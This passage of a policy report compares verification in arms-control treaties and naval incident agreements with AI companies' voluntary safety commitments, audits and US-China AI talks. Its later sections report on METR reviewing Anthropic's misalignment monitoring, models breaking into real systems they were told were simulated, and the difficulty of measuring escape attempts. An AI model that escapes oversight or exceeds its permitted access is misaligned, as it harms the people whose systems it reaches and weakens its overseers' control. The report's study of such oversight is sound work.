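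Such a baseline helps only if somebody reads the forms. In the 2024 poll, 77 per cent of the contact points saw value in members discussing the reports together, but members have no regular occasion to do so. An annual meeting where governments could question each other's entries might help more than adding another ten reports to the database.

### The working group since 2022

At the end of 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the Convention and put verification on the agenda for the first time in two decades. The group also had to design two new bodies, one to advise on scientific developments and another to arrange technical help for poorer members. The members gave the group 15 meeting days a year and urged it to finish before the end of 2025.

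It missed that date. In December 2025 the yearly meeting of members, scheduled for three days, ended on the first because Russia raised procedural objections, as it had in the previous two years (Guthrie, *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations*, CBW Events, 2025). Those objections had kept members from properly discussing the Convention's budget or the support unit's annual report since 2022. The working group held an extra session in February 2026 but made only "modest progress" on its last day, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026).

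The August session began badly, with several delegations refusing to formally agree to passages they had accepted in informal talks. The chair, a Brazilian ambassador, had marked these passages in yellow and wanted to turn them green to show formal agreement. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Russia and Iran as the two countries that had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States had objections too, including doubts about the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. Delegates also had to clarify a 2011 request for reports "biannually", which can mean twice a year or every two years in English, though the request was clear in the other five official languages.

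*The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that by the end of the session, negotiators had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text. They had completed the section on the declarations after a late compromise that balances proposals to change the forms with voluntary measures. "These meetings are funny because we can have agreement between USA and Iran," the chair remarked when both countries asked for more time to consider the compromise.

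The percentage makes the group look closer to success than it was. Under the usual diplomatic rule, agreement on individual paragraphs lapses unless the members adopt the whole report. The passages not yet agreed included some of the hardest, such as how far the new bodies would need consensus to act. On verification, the delegates had settled little beyond what later discussions might cover, so adopting the full report would not lead to laboratory inspections.

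The group's final session opened on 7 December 2026, with five working days left. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the Convention still provided no way to verify compliance, and warned that artificial intelligence and biotechnology were making biological weapons easier to develop (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". A review conference in 2027 will decide what to do with whatever the group adopts. The chair wanted some measures to take effect immediately at that conference, since members might otherwise have to wait for the next one, in 2032.

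## Agreements with precise rules or inspections: naval incidents and the INF Treaty

None of the three commitments described so far had a neutral body to decide whether a party had complied. That may explain their uneven record, but agreements that worked might have lacked one too. Two legally binding Cold War agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union offer a comparison. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules for warships and military aircraft that met on the high seas. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's bases.

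### Rules for captains

In the 1960s the Soviet navy grew from a coastal force into an ocean-going one, and its ships began to shadow the American fleet as closely as the Americans shadowed theirs. Captains steered at each other's ships to force them to turn away, and pilots flew low over the other side's decks. In 1967 Soviet and American warships collided in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. The damage was slight, but Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, suggested that future orders to American captains might cover the use of weapons (Griffiths 2010, *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*). In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed while making passes near an American aircraft carrier, killing its whole crew.

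The United States proposed talks that spring, but the Soviet government did not agree to them until November 1970. By then it had its own reasons to worry, as over 200 Soviet vessels had taken part in an exercise that year, and a Soviet interpreter later told the Americans privately that his admirals doubted whether some of their young captains could handle a ship at close quarters. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, think both sides probably acted mainly out of fear that a collision might escalate, possibly to nuclear war.

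John Warner, the US Secretary of the Navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the commander of the Soviet navy, signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. Most of its rules concern acts that a sailor on the other ship can see, and can usually judge without knowing why the captain did them. Crews may not simulate an attack by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or shine searchlights on their bridges. Pilots may not perform aerobatics over them. Ships must keep well clear of a carrier that is launching aircraft.

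The agreement does not define "well clear" as a distance in metres. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) reports that the Soviet side wanted a fixed minimum distance and the Americans refused. A fixed distance would have been easier to check, but it would have restricted surveillance, which neither navy meant to give up.

The two navies also adopted a shared code in 1974 so that captains could announce their next moves by flag, flashing light or radio. Signals in this code begin with "YV1" so that the other ship knows how to read them. The code helps prevent accidents when captains don't speak each other's language and both want to avoid a collision.

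### Complaints between admirals

The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008) sets out what an American captain does after a suspected breach. The ship first sends a short report with positions, speeds and signals, which the head of the navy can use to raise the matter with the Russian naval attaché in Washington. Within 15 working days, the ship submits a full account with a chronology, a chart and, if possible, video. The instruction recommends keeping part of the American ship in the foreground of the video, because a close-up of a gun barrel does not show where it is pointing. Crews must also write a report when the Russians accuse them of a breach.

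Officers from both navies review the evidence at a yearly meeting that alternates between the two countries. Nobody rules on who was right, and each navy decides whether to accept a complaint and how to respond. The procedure therefore falls short of full verification, although both sides bring better evidence than the members of most agreements do.

Confidentiality made it easier to admit fault. The American navy had a stamp marked "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY" for papers it would discuss at the meetings, according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute. A diplomat who attended in the mid-1980s heard a Soviet admiral admit that one of his pilots had broken the rules and promise to punish him.

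The yearly meetings continued through several crises. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States complained of eight incidents around the *Harlan County*, a landing ship watching a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's meeting. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) reports that a Pentagon lawyer objected, because Moscow could treat a postponement as an American breach and the meeting was the proper place to complain. The US delegation flew to Moscow on time but declined the usual lavish outings.

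The agreement faced a harder test in September 1983, when Soviet ships harassed American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage of a Korean airliner that a Soviet fighter had shot down. The Americans protested through the naval channel. The commander of the Pacific Fleet recalled that "the Soviets gave us trouble" but stopped when the Americans invoked the agreement (Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*). At the 1984 meeting, the Soviet officers made a special effort to restore confidence.

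The United States also showed restraint. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that his pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers after the Soviet side complained.

The channel also helped with an incident that the rules did not cover. In February 1988 two Soviet frigates deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea. The Americans were sailing through Soviet territorial waters to assert a right of passage that Moscow disputed, and the 1972 agreement applied only beyond those waters. The admirals discussed it anyway at their meeting four months later. Griffiths credits that conversation with helping the governments settle the dispute in 1989, when Moscow accepted that foreign warships could pass without asking permission.

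### Did the number of incidents fall?

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. He takes the figures from an article by a retired American admiral and does not say what counted as an incident. Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, but gave no number.

The timing fits this agreement better than it fit the 2015 hacking pledge, because most of the fall in hacking came before that pledge. But Redden and Saunders note that naval incidents also dropped markedly from late 1968 through 1969, when there was no agreement, before rising again in 1970. They attribute that drop partly to American complaints. US-Soviet relations were also improving in the early 1970s, which might have reduced incidents even without new rules.

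The later years offer stronger evidence that the agreement helped reduce incidents. If better relations alone had caused the fall, incidents should have returned to their old level after the invasion of Afghanistan, and Lehman's remark suggests they did not. In some specific cases, one navy also complained and the other changed what it was doing. However, most of the witnesses are American officers who valued the agreement, so they may have remembered its successes better than its failures.

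Zhang, a Chinese historian, is more sceptical. He argues that both governments wanted to reduce incidents in ways that suited their other aims, and that the agreement "merely changed the form of confrontation". That is largely true, but the two navies had promised only to follow each other more safely, and on the available evidence the agreement probably did reduce dangerous encounters. The yearly meetings were still being held in July 2017, three years after Russia annexed Crimea, according to U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* (2017).

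### Similar rules with China

The United States and China have held talks on military safety at sea under an agreement their defence ministries signed in January 1998. The drafters copied the confidential yearly meeting from the 1972 agreement but left out the signals. Redden and Saunders describe the 1998 agreement as vaguer, with no detailed rules for captains. The American officers wanted to agree on procedures, while the Chinese wanted to discuss the wider political dispute.

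The talks did not prevent the best-known incidents. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance aircraft near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for eleven days. In March 2009 five Chinese vessels harassed the *Impeccable*, an American surveillance ship. Two of them, both cargo ships, tried to snag the cable it was towing and then stopped directly in its path.

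In November 2014 the two ministries signed a memorandum with much more detailed rules for ships, and in September 2015 they added rules for encounters between aircraft. Together, these rules filled most of the gaps.

| Feature | United States and Soviet Union | United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the agreement | Naval leaders on behalf of their governments | Defence ministries |
| Ban on simulated attacks | 1972 | 2014 |
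| Rules for aircraft meeting aircraft | 1972 | 2015 |
| Signals | Their own code, from 1974 | A code that Pacific navies introduced in 2000 |
| Yearly meeting | Continued through crises, with a six-month delay in 1985 | China has suspended it over political disputes |

The new rules did not prevent a later rise in reported intercepts. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2023 CMPR Fact Sheet* (2023) counts more than 180 "coercive and risky" Chinese intercepts of American aircraft between the autumns of 2021 and 2023. According to the U.S. Air Force, Pentagon official Ely Ratner said this was more than in the previous decade. The department later reported that such intercepts had become less frequent since late 2023. These are all American counts, and an American official decided which intercepts were risky.

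The 2014 and 2015 rules were in place during both the rise and the fall, so they cannot explain either. The timing fits political events better. China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and Xi agreed to reopen military channels when he met Joe Biden in November 2023. The talks may have helped calm the pilots, or Xi may have ordered both the talks and the calmer flying for the same reasons. Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to command American forces in the region, believed the pilots had been acting on orders to be more aggressive.

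Redden and Saunders had already concluded in 2012 that the United States and China had enough rules for ships and that the trouble lay in China's motives. China objects to foreign military surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast, where the United States says any navy may operate. China hopes to make the United States give up these missions by making them more dangerous. One Chinese officer told American counterparts that his side cared about its people's safety but cared "about national security more". Rules for avoiding accidents are of limited use when one side uses the risk of an accident to apply pressure.

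The Soviet navy had less reason to behave this way, because by 1970 its own spy ships were operating off the American coast and were just as easy to harass. China had few similar missions in 2012. Redden and Saunders thought China's interests might change over the next 10 to 15 years as its navy grew, but the surge of 2021 to 2023 showed little sign of that change.

China's harassment had also shifted from its navy to non-military vessels. Pedrozo, writing before the 2014 rules, describes how the navy became less involved after 2001 as ships from the ocean and fisheries agencies took over, followed by trawlers and cargo ships. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) refers to encounters between "naval vessels and military aircraft". A trawler that blocks an American ship therefore falls outside its terms, though it may break the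 general rules on collisions at sea.

Part of the original design was also missing. The U.S. Naval Institute article notes that each side now tends to learn of incidents from social media, so a Chinese admiral is unlikely to admit that one of his pilots flew badly. It also argues that an agreement between ministries carries less weight in Beijing than one between governments, and recommends that the two presidents sign a new agreement.

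A presidential signature might make the meetings harder to cancel, but it would not change what China wants from an intercept. The parties' interests therefore explain more of the difference than the agreements' design does. Friendly relations explain little, since the United States and the Soviet Union were on very bad terms in 1983 and their navies still used the agreement. Both navies had ships and crews at risk, and neither stood to gain from a collision.

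The US–China talks have resumed. The two militaries met in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reports that they reviewed how both sides had applied the 2014 rules that year, but gives no findings.

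### Counting and destroying missiles

The INF Treaty required much more of its parties. In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach any capital in Western Europe. NATO responded in 1983 by deploying American Pershing II and cruise missiles. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

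A total ban is easier to check than a numerical limit. If a treaty allows 100 missiles, an inspector who finds one must know how many others exist to show that the limit has been exceeded. After the INF Treaty's deadline for destroying missiles, a single missile of a banned type was enough to prove a breach.

The two governments began by exchanging lists of their missiles, launchers and bases, with photographs and measurements. Inspectors then visited the bases to check the lists, and later returned to watch the missiles and launchers being destroyed. They could also make surprise visits, up to 20 a year at first. A team named the site only after landing in the country, and the hosts had to take the team there within nine hours.

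Each side also kept inspectors outside one of the other's factories. The Americans lived at Votkinsk in the Urals, where the plant that had assembled the SS-20 still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe the two missiles as identical from the outside. Inspectors told them apart with detectors that measured neutrons from the warheads. The readings differed because the SS-25 carried one warhead and the SS-20 carried three.

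By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. They could keep the nuclear material and guidance systems, so the treaty did not directly reduce their stocks of warheads. Its effect is still much clearer than that of the ban on biological weapons, because the United States had already given up its biological arsenal before that ban. Under the INF Treaty, both governments destroyed new missiles that they had spent years and a great deal of money deploying. Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending anyway, but he probably would not have scrapped the whole SS-20 force unless the United States removed its missiles from Europe in return.

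### The 9M729 and the end of the treaty

The treaty provided for only thirteen years of inspections, which ended on 31 May 2001. The ban itself had no end date, so each government then relied on its satellites and other intelligence, and on a joint commission where the two could discuss complaints but neither could outvote the other.

American officials say that Russia began testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, in the late 2000s. They raised it privately in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in July 2014. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, explained how American officials thought Russia had hidden the breach. The treaty allowed either country to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. He said Russia first fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to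 less than 500. Each flight could pass for a permitted test, but together the flights allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

Russia at first denied that any such missile existed. After the United States identified it as the 9M729 in 2017, Russia acknowledged the missile but said its maximum range was 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed a launcher and a missile container near Moscow. American officials stayed away because looking at a missile's container does not reveal its range. NATO's members had endorsed the American accusation the month before, although the public never saw most of the evidence. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia had fired the missile at their country and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres.

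Russia made three accusations of its own. The most serious concerned the Mk 41 launchers at an American missile-defence base in Romania and at another planned in Poland. American ships fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from the same type of launcher, so Russia argued that the treaty banned them on land. The United States replied that the launchers in Romania lacked the software and equipment to fire a Tomahawk. Russia also objected to the target missiles that the United States uses to test its defences, which fly like the banned missiles, and to armed drones, which it said met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. The United States answered that the treaty permitted the target missiles and that drones, unlike cruise missiles, return from their flights.

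The accusation about the launchers was harder to dismiss than the other two because an outsider could not confirm what software they contained. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a cruise missile from an Mk 41 launcher on land. The test broke no rule by then. It showed that a land-based Mk 41 could fire a cruise missile, but it did not prove that the launchers in Romania could.

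Inspections might not have settled either dispute even if they had continued after 2001. The treaty gave inspectors access mainly to declared sites, but the dispute over the 9M729 was about its range, which they would have needed flight-test data to check. A visit to Romania could have been more useful if the Americans had let Russian experts examine the launchers, but the two governments never agreed on this.

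Donald Trump's administration gave formal notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August. The administration also complained that China, which had never joined, had built a large force of the missiles the treaty denied to the United States. Russian compliance would not have removed that objection. Still, the treaty had kept these missiles out of the American and Russian arsenals for about two decades, including several years at the end without inspectors.

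### What ships and missiles had that software lacks

A sailor can film a gun turning towards his ship, and an inspector can count missile containers as they leave a factory. Software is harder to verify because it can be copied in seconds and deleted without leaving physical evidence. Fujimoto and Benz point out that INF inspectors relied on physical measurements that experts on both sides could repeat, while AI researchers have no comparable method for detecting a harmful system in advance. The dispute over the Romanian launchers was an early example of this problem, since the hardware was in plain view and the disagreement was about what its software allowed it to do.

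The naval agreement also relied on both sides wanting to avoid accidents. Governments may similarly want to keep AI systems from escaping their operators' control, but they are less likely to share an interest in preventing an intrusion that one of them has ordered.

Soviet and American officers included a rule for computer networks in their 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities, which was modelled on the naval one. The rule covers interference with command and control networks. According to the European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016), a side that detects harmful interference may notify the other. If the other side then finds that its own activities are responsible, it must stop them quickly. The procedure needs no outside attribution or proof of intent, so it is well suited to a jammed radio frequency or a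 badly aimed test. But it relies on the side causing the interference to investigate itself, and a government that had deliberately entered the other's network could reply that it had found nothing.

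## What AI companies promised governments and what they did

In 2023 a group of AI companies signed one document containing eight promises, some exact and some very loose. Researchers can therefore compare how the same companies treated each promise, which agreements between states do not allow. The companies also answer to governments that could turn the promises into law, whereas no state has that power over another.

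### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Joe Biden's administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, set out in a three-page White House document, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more companies joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

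The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4, so a signatory could release a slightly weaker model that the promises did not cover. For the September group, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model. When the first seven companies signed, Fortune (2023) pointed out that some promises called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

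At a summit at Bletchley Park in England that November, four developers made a narrower promise to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). This promise needed little interpretation because it depended on whether the institute had a model before its release.

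At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included xAI, Samsung, G42 of Abu Dhabi and Zhipu of China, and others had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework saying what level of risk it would not accept. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level. Each company sets the level for itself, much as each Wassenaar member decides which sales to refuse. Outsiders can easily check whether a framework exists, but a company can avoid having to stop by setting the level high.

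### Scoring the 2023 promises

The White House created no procedure for checking whether the companies kept their promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built one in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage quoted from the text, and applied them to all 16 companies. A company earned a point if its own published documents showed it had done what the passage described. They ignored leaks and press reports and stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024.

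OpenAI came top with 25 of the 30 points, and the average was 53 per cent.

| Signed | Scores (per cent) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon 67, Meta 67, Inflection 37 | 69 |
| September 2023 | IBM 53, Nvidia 50, Salesforce 50, Palantir 47, Cohere 43, Scale AI 40, Adobe 37, Stability AI 37 | 45 |
| July 2024 | Apple 13 | 13 |

The scores varied even more between promises. In the table, "red-teaming" means that a company attacks its own model to find dangerous behaviour. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

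| Promise | Examples of what earned a point | Average (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | A watermark, or a tool that detects the company's own output | 92 |
| Public reporting | Published capabilities, limitations and safety tests | 64 |
| Research on societal risks | Safety research, steps to protect children | 55 |
| Sharing information | Membership of a forum, private disclosure to government | 53 |
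| Red-teaming | Tests by staff and outsiders, covering every listed risk | 35 |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support for climate or cancer research, training for workers | 35 |
| Reporting by outsiders | Payments for finding flaws in AI systems | 34 |
| Security of model weights | Restricted access, a programme to detect insider threats | 23 |

The top score overstates the companies' performance, because those that make no audio or images received full credit for marking them. Anthropic earned four of its 24 points this way. The average was still 84 per cent among the eight companies whose models produce audio or images. Six of those eight help to run the industry body that sets the standard.

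The lowest average score, for weight security, is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues report it as 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another, because they give Palantir all three points in their tables but none in their text. Weight security scores lowest on either figure.

### Breach or silence

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public proof, so a firm with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero for security. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight headings.

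That is a reasonable defence for the low score on model weights, since detailing a company's protections would help anyone planning to steal the weights. But at least one company met each of the three security indicators based on public documents, so the others could probably have disclosed more. Some signatories also had little to protect because they develop few models of their own.

The defence does not work for payments to outsiders who find flaws, because a company that offers a reward has to tell somebody about it. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on this promise. Salesforce, for example, pointed to its reward programme for security flaws but did not say that it covered AI systems. Most of the eight had probably not done what they promised.

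Public reporting offers the clearest evidence of breach, because the companies promised to publish the documents that are missing. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps sell them, but only five published safety evaluations of their leading model, and only five published the results of adversarial testing. The promise let companies withhold safety evaluations that would be irresponsible to release, and some of the July signatories' models may have been too weak for it to cover. These exceptions might excuse several of the eleven companies that published no safety evaluations, but probably not all of them.

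Vague promises did not score worst. Wang and colleagues gave companies the benefit of the doubt where the wording was loose. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues had less room to be generous with a precise promise, such as paying for reports of flaws. The averages therefore partly reflect how easy each point was to earn.

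The scorers' disagreements are a better measure of how vague the text was. Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately and disagreed on 117 of the 480 results, which they attributed partly to ambiguous wording and partly to uneven documentation. An official who wanted to accuse a company of breaking its word would have faced the same difficulty.

The study does not show that the pledge changed what the companies did. The early signatories scored higher, but Wang and colleagues suspect that these companies' business practices already fitted the commitments better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other signatories. That may reflect the forum's technical guidance, or the fact that the richest developers have the largest safety teams. The study has no scores for companies that never signed, or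 from before July 2023, for comparison.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic scored second highest, and Wang and colleagues recommend its page matching commitments to actions as a model for other companies. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to slow or stop development if it could not show that the risks were under control, whatever its competitors did. This was one of the most demanding promises any AI company had made, and Anthropic dropped it in the third version of the policy in February 2026.

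*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an argument about the change between Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin listed the change among nine reasons to doubt what the company stands for. He also objected that a compliance framework Anthropic had written alongside the policy contained no binding rules on how the company uses its models internally.

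Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. He argued that Anthropic improves the industry by showing that a company can build AI responsibly, and that this works much better when the company is at the frontier. If he is right, Anthropic could lose the position that gives it influence by stopping while its competitors continue. He also listed safety decisions that had cost the company money, including strict biological safeguards, a delay to its Mythos model and support for a California AI law when regulation was unpopular.

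Those decisions are evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives something up for safety. They are a poor substitute for the old promise, because Anthropic chose when to make each of them, and outsiders valued the promise because it would have applied even when stopping was inconvenient. However, the promise did not require any competitor to stop if Anthropic did, so Anthropic stood to lose more by keeping it as competition intensified. By September 2026, Amodei was calling on the whole industry to slow down.

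The change is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic signed in Seoul, but it is also hard to call it a breach, because each signatory sets its own limits and can change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the company's risk thresholds for the automation of AI research and the development of novel biological and chemical weapons.

### The accord of September 2026

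The 2023 text did not specify who would do the auditing. Under the White House Accord, which six companies signed on 29 September, each company hires its own auditor.

The original accord contained no dates, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December at a meeting with a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must have an internal safety team and an external auditor by 31 December, but faces no penalty if it does not. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that deadlines for board reviews and minimum standards for internal controls follow in January. The standards are due by the 31st, so the companies have to choose their auditors a month before they settle what the auditors should check against.

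The dates are still an improvement on 2023. In January anyone will be able to ask each company for its auditor's name, but judging the quality of the audit will be much harder because the findings go to the company's board.

The administration has a separate voluntary framework for reviewing frontier AI systems, which supports an executive order of 2 June. On 9 September, a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). While the text is secret, outsiders cannot judge whether a company has followed it.

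### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to verify its safety practices and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive such access. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The evaluators would see this material and publish their conclusions.

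Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot block their reports but can require some redactions. OpenAI announced similar arrangements in November with METR and three other organisations. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

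Five days after the October announcement, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, but the reviewers had worked under older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

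The section they reviewed covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that Anthropic had just raised its own estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low". The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

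So reading one confidential document was enough to change an outsider's view of the safeguards, but checking whether the document was accurate and complete would require access to the company's data and staff.

METR had that access for its next assessment. The equivalent of two and a half full-time employees worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

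METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that redactions had been made and describe how far its findings depended on the missing material, but readers still have to trust its judgement because they cannot check that material themselves.

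Close access did reveal a difference between what Anthropic said publicly and privately. The public version of the August report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, giving a central estimate just under two but calling an overall speed-up above two "plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

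METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR had been more critical of Anthropic's February report. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was "very low".

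Outside scrutiny can also help a company find problems it had missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems that they had been told were simulations. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff found the fourth incident just by preparing material for METR, much as a government filling in a biological declaration can rediscover a laboratory it had forgotten.

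Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of these METR employees. METR's published criticisms suggest that these ties have not stopped it from criticising, and it took no payment for the November assessment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The objection about authority is stronger, because METR lacks the legal powers of a bank supervisor and can only publish its findings, subject to redaction.

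In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies do not make standardised claims that anyone could prove false, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. More staff and legal powers would not solve this problem. Even the speed of research is hard to measure. After eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. If Anthropic had promised to stop when research reached twice the old rate, METR could not have said with confidence whether the company had kept its promise.

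## What the United States and China have agreed on AI since 2024

The United States and China have mostly promised each other to talk about AI, whereas AI companies have promised tests and audits. Since 2024 the two countries' leaders have agreed on one principle about nuclear weapons, a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. American officials also describe a wider understanding about military decisions, which China has not confirmed. Outsiders usually have to work out what was agreed from each government's separate account.

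### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Officials from the two countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their first government talks on AI. They issued no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their industry.

According to Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, the United States sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls on chips. The Chinese delegation therefore had few people who could answer detailed questions about testing models, and the American technical experts could not grant China's request.

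In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and, according to the White House, affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's summary of the meeting included the same point. This is still the clearest promise about the use of AI that both governments have publicly accepted.

The promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons required no change from the United States, because it had adopted a similar policy in 2022. It may have required none from China either, since few leaders would want software to start a nuclear war on its own. It is a shallow commitment by the standard of depth that Downs and colleagues propose. Its main use is that China is now on record, and others can build on that.

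Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing has proposed bringing in other nuclear powers, including Russia, and agreeing on detailed red lines, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter from May 2026. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

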